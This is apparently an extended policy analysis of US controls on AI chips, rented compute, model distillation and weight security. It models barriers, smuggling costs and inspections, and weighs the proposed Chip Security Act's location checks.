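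None of these estimates isolates the effect of a particular control. Chinese labs have fewer chips, but they also have fewer people. Qian says in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that chip controls failed, since the gap narrowed during three years of tightening them. But it might have narrowed faster without the controls, and nobody can observe whether it would have.

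### When delay is worth having

AISI calls the lag in hacking skills "preparation time" for defenders, who can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar skills are available to everyone. That time can be short. In April, two closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. By late July, Moonshot was about to publish the weights of Kimi K3, which could complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the best closed models.

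Defenders also have to use the time that a delay gives them. Epoch AI found in October that the open model GLM-5.3 could study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each. A software company would have benefited from the delay only if it had spent the previous six months learning to deliver its fixes faster.

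A few months' delay can be decisive when the main danger is the first use of a new capability, before anybody has a defence. Suppose a new American model can find unknown flaws in the software that runs power stations, and the operators need five months to fix them. An adversary who is six months behind finds the flaws fixed, while one who is four months behind has a month to attack.

Delay also matters more if the lead compounds. The Decoder notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers all say their models already speed up their own research. Suppose the leader builds a model that doubles its pace, and a rival gets one as good six months later. By then, the leader has made as much progress as it would have in a year at the old pace. The rival is still six months behind, but those six months now represent twice as much progress. Distillation would narrow the gap if the rival could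 copy the newer models.

Some people want the United States to have a lead in AI so that it can slow down without falling behind. Dario Amodei of Anthropic writes, in an essay that Qian quotes, that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible" to have room to pace AI development. He argues that if they slow down by more than the lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. This is a serious problem for the argument, because a country that always wants a larger lead may never decide that it can slow down.

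The Asia Society reply argues instead for using the time to establish American chips and software in world markets, and for keeping the controls until then. But Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61 percent among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter is a service for switching between models, so its customers may care more about price than most people do. Still, American companies don't seem to be winning that market while the controls hold China back. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that controls may buy time but can no longer determine who leads in AI, and that the United States also has to attract engineers, investors and foreign users.

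Delay is worth much less when a capability is just as dangerous whenever it arrives. Suppose once a model can help people make a biological weapon, there is a 1 percent chance each year that somebody uses it to do so. Delaying the model by a year avoids one year of that risk, but the risk in later years stays the same unless somebody uses the extra time to improve vaccines or disease monitoring.

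### Whether the controls speed up China's own industry

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the policy of giving up the Chinese market has "largely backfired". In May he said Huawei was "flourishing in our absence" and had begun to export its technology (Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*). In prepared remarks for Congress on 1 December, he argued that restrictions could give Huawei a protected home market from which to expand abroad, and compared this to American mistakes over 5G mobile networks (IBTimes UK's *We Cannot Make the Same Mistake*). He accepts that national security must limit exports and says America should get the most advanced chips first.

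Huang's company would profit from looser rules, but people who don't sell chips make similar arguments. In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, says that Washington is pushing Chinese companies towards local suppliers and so building the rival it fears. He adds that controls on compute can work only if they cover more and more of the digital economy. The November rule supports that point, since controlling chips turned out to require controlling what foreign data centres do with them.

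The argument depends on how much sooner the controls make China self-sufficient in chips. Suppose they keep Chinese labs six months behind where they would otherwise be for as long as China needs foreign chips. If they bring self-sufficiency forward from 2035 to 2034, the United States gets a long period of advantage and loses only one year of Chinese dependence. If they bring it forward to 2029, the United States gets only a few years of advantage and loses six years of that dependence.

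China wanted its own chip industry before 2022. The Asia Society reply dates the effort to 2014, and The Cipher Brief cites an industry estimate of well over $150 billion in government spending from 2014 to 2030. But the effort may have intensified under the controls. Spending on chipmaking equipment rose by more than half in early 2025, and Huawei's founder said he was leading a network of over 2,000 companies that aimed for more than 70 percent self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028. Rasser calls that date "not credible" for the most advanced chips.

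Beijing's advice to hold off on buying H200s weakens Huang's case. If China turns down chips it is allowed to buy, looser American rules may not win the market back.

Huang's statement that China has "all the chips they need" is also hard to reconcile with the labs' experience. One of Reuters' sources says the computing capacity available in China couldn't replace what Moonshot rents abroad. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reports that DeepSeek had to postpone a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use those chips, so Beijing was partly responsible for the delay.

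Extra demand helps Huawei only if it can make more chips or improve the ones it makes. Sanders therefore thinks controls on chipmaking equipment matter most for keeping China from building an industry that could overtake America's. Someone could accept Huang's argument about chips and still refuse to sell the equipment. Amodei opposes selling either, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant who has called for looser controls, told VOA that 2027 will be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. If it can, the controls will remain effective for less time than their supporters hope.

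Beijing's behaviour suggests that the controls hurt China, although Chinese state press presents them as both ineffective and harmful to America. Beijing suspended its own restrictions on rare earths in a deal that also suspended the affiliates rule, and it would have had little reason to bargain over controls that did no damage. In the state press, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) repeated the 3 percent figure and emphasised that more Chinese developers were catching up with DeepSeek. *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026) quotes the director of a Beijing research institute, who expects stricter compliance to lead Nvidia to restrict itself and gradually lose its competitive edge.

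### Levi's argument and a state that keeps trying

In *On Nuclear Terrorism* (2007), the security scholar Michael Levi argued that several imperfect defences can deter an attack that none of them could reliably stop. Potter explains the reasoning in *Using Murphy's Law Against Nuclear Terrorists*. Terrorists have to get nuclear material, build a bomb, deliver it and set it off, while the defence has to succeed at only one of these stages. Many terrorist groups are also cautious about tactics. Their members may be willing to die, but not in an operation that is likely to fail. A defence can therefore help by making an attack look more likely to fail, even if the defence itself would often fail.

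Levi compared this with cocaine smuggling. American officials estimated in 2004 that a shipment leaving South America for the United States had a 35 to 70 percent chance of arriving. Drug smugglers can make money at those odds, but a group with a single supply of uranium might not want to risk losing it.

Chip smugglers are more like drug smugglers. At those odds, a smuggler has to send between

1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.4 and 1 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 2.9

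shipments for each one that arrives. If the lost chips cost $25,000 each, every chip that gets through costs between about $36,000 and $71,000, before anybody pays the smuggler for his risk. A state that badly wants chips can pay that. The defences have raised its costs and limited how much it can buy with a given budget, but they haven't deterred it.

Repeated failure only delays a thief who needs one success, such as a spy trying to steal model weights. Suppose he has to pass four barriers, each with a 0.5 chance of success, and starts again whenever he fails. His chance on each attempt is 0.5⁴, or one in 16, so he needs 16 attempts on average. If each attempt takes two months, the theft takes an average of 32 months, and the model will be out of date by then. If an AI system can make an attempt every day, the same barriers delay the theft by an average of only 16 days.

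Levi's argument can still apply to a state if failure makes it lose something that money can't easily replace. A failed theft may expose an agent or a software flaw that took years to find. A public scandal can also lead to tighter controls, as the Megaspeed affair did in November. But there is little sign of deterrence when the only penalty is losing some accounts, since the Alibaba campaign began soon after the White House warned about distillation.

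Potter also warns that badly designed American policy could strengthen the terrorists it is meant to stop. Huang makes a similar complaint about chip controls and Huawei. In both cases, the defender has to weigh the attempts a barrier prevents against the effort it provokes.

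## Strengthening the weakest layer versus adding a new one

A government with more money for controls could hire inspectors, require chips to report their location, or help AI companies guard their weights. Whether it should improve an existing barrier or build a new one depends on how the barriers are arranged.

### Spending on a single route

Suppose an adversary has to pass two barriers, with chances of 0.8 and 0.1. His chance of passing both is 0.08. The defender can afford one of three improvements:

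| Improvement | Chance at that barrier | Chance of passing the whole route |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the weak barrier | falls from 0.8 to 0.7 | 0.07 |
| Strengthen the strong barrier | falls from 0.1 to 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Add a third barrier | falls from 1 to 0.6 | 0.048 |

The best option is to improve the barrier that was already stronger. The chance of getting through a route is the product of the chances of passing each barrier on it, so the improvement that helps most is the one that cuts one of those chances by the largest proportion. The first improvement cuts the chance of passing its barrier by an eighth, the second by half and the third by two-fifths. The same rule applies to adding a barrier, because a missing barrier is one that everybody passes.

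The 0.6 has to hold for adversaries who have already passed the first two barriers. If the new barrier checked the same papers as an old one, the figure might be 0.95, and adding the barrier would then be the worst of the three options.

If the aim is to make the route expensive for an attacker, the defender should buy whatever adds the most to the attacker's costs per dollar, because those costs add up along the route.

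### Spending across several routes

When the adversary can choose his route, strengthening the defenses on any but the easiest does nothing. Suppose three routes take him 10, 40 and 60 units of effort, and the defender has a budget of 100 units. Each unit spent on a single route adds 1 to the effort that route takes. The defender can also build a barrier common to all three routes, which adds 1 to each for every 2 units spent.

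| Spending | Cost of the three routes | Adversary's cheapest |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10, 40, 60 | 10 |
| 30 on the first route | 40, 40, 60 | 40 |
| 40 more, split between the first two | 60, 60, 60 | 60 |
| The last 30, split among all three | 70, 70, 70 | 70 |
| The last 30 on the common barrier instead | 75, 75, 75 | 75 |

While one route is cheapest, the defender can raise the adversary's cost by 1 by spending 1 unit on that route. Once two routes are equally cheap, he has to strengthen both, which takes 2 units, the same as getting that increase from the common barrier. Once three are equally cheap, strengthening them all takes 3 units, so the common barrier is the better buy. Starting with the common barrier would have been a mistake, because spending all 100 units on it would raise the cost of the cheapest route to only 60.

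That changes if the defender has missed a route. If a fourth route costs the adversary 25 and the common barrier covers it too, the spending in the table's last row lets him in for 40. Spending all 100 units on the common barrier would have raised the cost of the fourth route to 75 and left the cheapest route at 60. A defender who isn't sure he has found every route should spend more on barriers that all routes share.

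Real routes also share steps, and many barriers can't be added in small increments. *Shortest-Path Network Interdiction* (Israeli and Wood, 2002) treats this problem. One side has a limited budget for blocking or lengthening links in a network and tries to make the shortest remaining path as long as possible. The other side then takes that path. One way to solve the problem is to propose a set of links to block, find the shortest path left, add it to a list of paths that the next proposal must deal with, and repeat until no proposal does better.

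The method matters because always fixing the easiest route first can be a mistake. Suppose the two easiest routes take an adversary 10 and 12 units of effort, and the third takes 30. A defender with $3 million could block the first route for $1 million, but couldn't then afford to block the second, which costs $3 million. For the same $3 million, the defender could instead block a link that both routes share, which would force the adversary onto the third.

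### Fighting on several fronts

In Israeli and Wood's model, the adversary sees the barriers and picks a path. In Clark and Konrad's *Asymmetric Conflict* (2007), both sides fight on several fronts at once, and the defender loses if the attacker wins on any one of them.

A simple version shows how much the number of fronts matters. Let the prize be worth 80 to each side, and let the defender's chance of holding a front equal his share of the total effort there. With one front, each side does best to spend 20. The defender holds it half the time, so he comes out 40 − 20 = 20 ahead on average. With two fronts, each side spends 10 on each. The defender holds both only a quarter of the time, and his average gain is

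80 × ¼ − 20 = 0.

With three fronts, the same calculation leaves the defender 5 worse off than giving up at the start. Clark and Konrad found that defenders in this position sometimes surrender without a fight, and that with enough fronts a defender gains nothing even if he has an advantage on each.

Governments do neglect fronts that look hopeless, though they don't usually surrender. The model suggests that eliminating a front can be worth more than a modest advantage on every front. The model fits the theft of weights better than it fits chips, where winning one front may not be enough for the attacker.

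### Waiting to see where attacks come

All these rules assume that the defender knows what each route costs the adversary. Böhme and Moore (2009) drop this assumption in *The Iterated Weakest Link*. In their model, the defender knows only roughly which points are weak. An attacker repeatedly targets the weakest point that is still worth attacking, and each attack shows the defender one weak point. If he is uncertain enough, he does better to start with few defences and add more where attacks occur.

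For example, a company has ten possible weak points and can fix each for $1 million. Only three are weak enough to attract an attacker, but the company doesn't know which. Fixing all ten costs $10 million. If it instead repairs each weak point only after an attack, it suffers three attacks and makes three repairs. Waiting is cheaper if each attack causes a $1 million loss, because the total is $6 million, but at $5 million per attack the total rises to $18 million and fixing all ten first is cheaper. Böhme and Moore point out that waiting is also less attractive when repairs cost more than building the defences in from the start.

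Waiting for an attack would be a bad policy for model weights. A company that put the loss from one theft at the $78 million it cost to train GPT-4 would fix all ten points at once. It also might never notice a theft by a state, so it couldn't count on learning from one. Developers can still learn from attacks that do them little harm, such as break-ins by researchers they have invited or failed attempts on a competitor.

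Böhme and Moore's advice suits fake accounts much better. A developer that finds a distillation campaign after a million exchanges has lost something, but it can change its filters before the next million. Smuggling is in between. Investigators learn a new method from each case while most of the adversary's demand is still unmet, but a government that takes years to respond, as the US government did with rented compute, loses the advantage of waiting.

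### Sagan on adding guards

After the September 2001 attacks, many people wanted more guards at American nuclear plants. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards might produce less security, for three reasons.

Adding guards can introduce a kind of common-cause error, because every guard is also a potential insider, and one traitor may be able to defeat the rest. Two of Indira Gandhi's own bodyguards killed her in 1984. This risk can outweigh the benefit of more guards. Suppose a site has a 2 percent chance of an outside attack each year. Each guard halves the chance that the attack succeeds, but has a 0.1 percent chance of attacking the site himself.

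| Guards | Successful outside attack | Attack by a guard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00% | 0 | 2.00% |
| 1 | 1.00% | 0.10% | 1.10% |
| 2 | 0.50% | 0.20% | 0.70% |
| 4 | 0.13% | 0.40% | 0.53% |
| 8 | 0.01% | 0.80% | 0.81% |

Four guards are better than two, but eight are worse.

Guards may also shirk because they expect others to do the work. One inspector who misses 10 percent of violations when working alone catches more than two who each miss over 32 percent. Even if the two fail independently, together they miss more than 0.32 × 0.32, or about 10.2 percent.

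The third problem is overconfidence, since people take more risks when they feel protected. Each booster joint on the space shuttle Challenger had two rubber seals. Managers knew that hot gas was damaging the first seal, but kept flying partly because they trusted the second.

There are good replies to all three. The first few guards in the table do far more good than harm, so the argument is only against adding guards indefinitely. A site can also arrange their duties so that no guard can open the vault alone. Testing each guard separately, for instance by sending a fake intruder past him, makes shirking easier to prevent, because a good overall record can hide a guard who does nothing. And people don't always offset extra safety by taking more risks. Cohen and Einav (2003) found that American seat-belt laws reduced deaths, with no significant evidence that drivers became more careless.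 Sagan himself claimed only that more guards may reduce security.

### Chip location checks

In 2026 Congress came close to adding a new control against chip smuggling. The Chip Security Act would make exporters show that advanced AI chips are still where they are supposed to be. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The Senate included it, along with two other measures on chips, in its version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On 3 December the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to put all three in the final bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). Congress had not yet passed that bill, though it has passed a defence bill every year for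 half a century.

The act lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a House version from June, lists regular audits of the buyer's site, statements from a trusted company that it still has the chips, and location checks by "ping".

A ping is a short message from a server in a known place, which the chip answers using a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore. A chip there can't answer a server in Singapore in less than

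2 × 2,600 ÷ 200 = 26 milliseconds.

If a chip that should be in Singapore always takes longer to respond than expected from there, somebody should investigate. The chip can delay its response to seem farther away, but it can't seem closer unless a smuggler extracts its key and has an accomplice near the server respond for it.

The result is imprecise. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a research centre's estimate that it is accurate to about 20 miles at best, and Tang and Tran say early versions were accurate only to a few hundred miles. Near a border, such a check could flag honest owners and miss smuggled chips. Tang and Tran therefore see it as a way to decide which sites to visit.

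Location checks cover smuggling, one of the four ways to obtain compute. They do little about renting, because knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal who is using it (TecnoAndroid, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*, 2026). They also don't affect Chinese-made chips or chips that China buys legally. Legal purchases could exceed all smuggling. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, while Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling in all of 2025 is 480,000 H100-equivalents. However, none of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China.

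The other two measures in the defence bill matter for this reason. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months and includes provisions against renting such chips abroad. The Match Act would restrict the machines China needs to make its own. Together the three acts would put barriers on all four branches, as the rule about levelling routes recommends, but they would still leave decisions on older chips like the H200 to the Commerce Department.

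The government's own cost is small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. This leaves out most of what the chip industry would pay, because the office doesn't count conditions on export licences as mandates.

The industry's objections are about feasibility and lost sales. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association's warning that the required mechanisms are "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". He compares the act to a 1998 law that put American satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign companies responded by selling satellites without American parts, and he fears chip buyers will also avoid American products.

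Nvidia has since weakened the first objection. On 30 November it said that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report a chip's location. The tool is free, according to Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. It covers more than 100,000 chips so far, which is at most a few percent of the world's AI compute, and Nvidia hasn't disclosed a penalty for refusing it, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

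The objection about lost sales is harder to judge. CAIS Action Fund, a group that campaigns for the act, argues that location checks would let BIS approve more exports because it could see where the chips went. But the budget office expects BIS to deny more licences. Under Huizenga's version, the department would consider looser rules for chips that have the checks, and could waive the requirements if they put American companies at too great a disadvantage.

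The checks also bring new weaknesses. Nvidia's software sends its readings to a service Nvidia runs, so the government would rely even more on one company. Only the Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin generations can prove cryptographically that their hardware is genuine, so false reports should be easier to produce for H100s and H200s. Extra software on every server may give hackers another way in, and Huizenga's version requires a study of that risk. His version doesn't direct the department to require a remote off switch, which would be a tempting target for hackers. The overconfidence Sagan describes could appear if inspectors stop visiting sites whose chips all report the right country.

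*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by an author with no legal background, criticises the March version for allowing "periodic" audits. An owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can prepare for them, as the Super Micro defendants allegedly did with their dummy servers. Rehman also objects that the department would have a year to impose the first requirements, twice as long as in the 2025 version. At last year's rate, smugglers could move almost half a million more H100-equivalents in that time.

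### Identity checks for model access

Stricter identity checks would make it harder to use a model through an account or to train a rival on its answers, but they would do nothing about stolen or published weights. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways to monitor or restrict models in use. The technology for 15 of them is already in commercial use, but none of the 20 is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

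Ansari also explains why checking a model's users is harder than checking customers who rent chips for training. Training customers are usually large companies that commit to long jobs, while a model's users send too many small requests, many of them automated, for anyone to examine each one by hand.

Identity checks alone may add very little to a determined lab's costs. If better checks made each usable false identity $100 more expensive, the 3,500 accounts behind the Alibaba campaign would have cost an extra $350,000. If the developer also limited each account to a tenth of the requests those accounts made, the same campaign would need 35,000 accounts, and the checks would add ten times as much to its cost, or $3.5 million.

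This reduces honest customers' privacy and inconveniences them. To find one customer behind many accounts, the developer would have to compare payment details, working hours and patterns of use. Tang and Tran warn that similar monitoring of rented compute would mainly burden academics, start-ups and ordinary firms. The developer would also have to store many more identity documents, which a thief could copy and use to get past the same checks elsewhere.

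Some customers will respond to stricter checks by leaving. Gomes cites a 2025 survey in which 69 percent of cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisations had banned. Employees avoiding an office rule aren't foreign adversaries, but they show how readily people switch when a substitute is easy to get. For an adversary who would be satisfied with a published model, stricter checks add difficulty to a route that was already harder than using that model.

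### Higher security for weights

Better security for model weights protects only against theft, but it may replace a barrier that a state can probably get past with one that it can't.

The gain is larger if developers improve together. Take again five developers that each have a 10 percent chance of losing their weights in a year. If one of them halves its risk, the chance of at least one theft falls only from 41 to 38 percent. If all five cut theirs by a fifth, it falls to

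1 − 0.92⁵ ≈ 34 percent.

A common minimum level of security is therefore worth more than excellent security at one company. Reaching the levels meant to stop state attackers presumably takes longer than the six to twelve months RAND gives for level three.

Higher security slows research, because fewer people can work with the weights directly. It also creates a version of Sagan's insider problem, because anyone who administers the controls may be able to bypass them. Anthropic, for example, moved more than 100 specialists to security this year.

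### More enforcement staff

BIS wants to raise its enforcement budget by $179 million, to $301 million. Of the four measures, this comes closest to a common barrier, because the same investigators cover smuggled chips, rented compute and illegal sales of chipmaking equipment. But their work has little to do with stolen weights or a domestic criminal group.

Hiring more staff also makes the regime depend more on one agency, BIS. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the case went to the Justice Department. A department spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. If officials above the investigators can stop a case, hiring more investigators may not help. Tang and Tran ask whether the intelligence agencies are now better placed to support enforcement. A second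 agency would have different weaknesses from BIS, but each might leave difficult cases to the other.

Inspection staff and location checks are worth more together than apart. If 50 of 1,000 foreign data centres had passed chips on to smugglers, inspectors making 70 visits a year to randomly chosen sites would find three or four of the 50. Doubling the number of inspectors to allow 140 visits would find another three or four.

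Suppose a new location check flags 45 of the 50 guilty sites and, by mistake, 95 honest ones. Seventy visits to flagged sites would then find about 22 guilty ones, and 140 visits would find all 45. The check makes the extra inspectors more than six times as useful, but without inspectors it produces only a list of 140 suspected sites.
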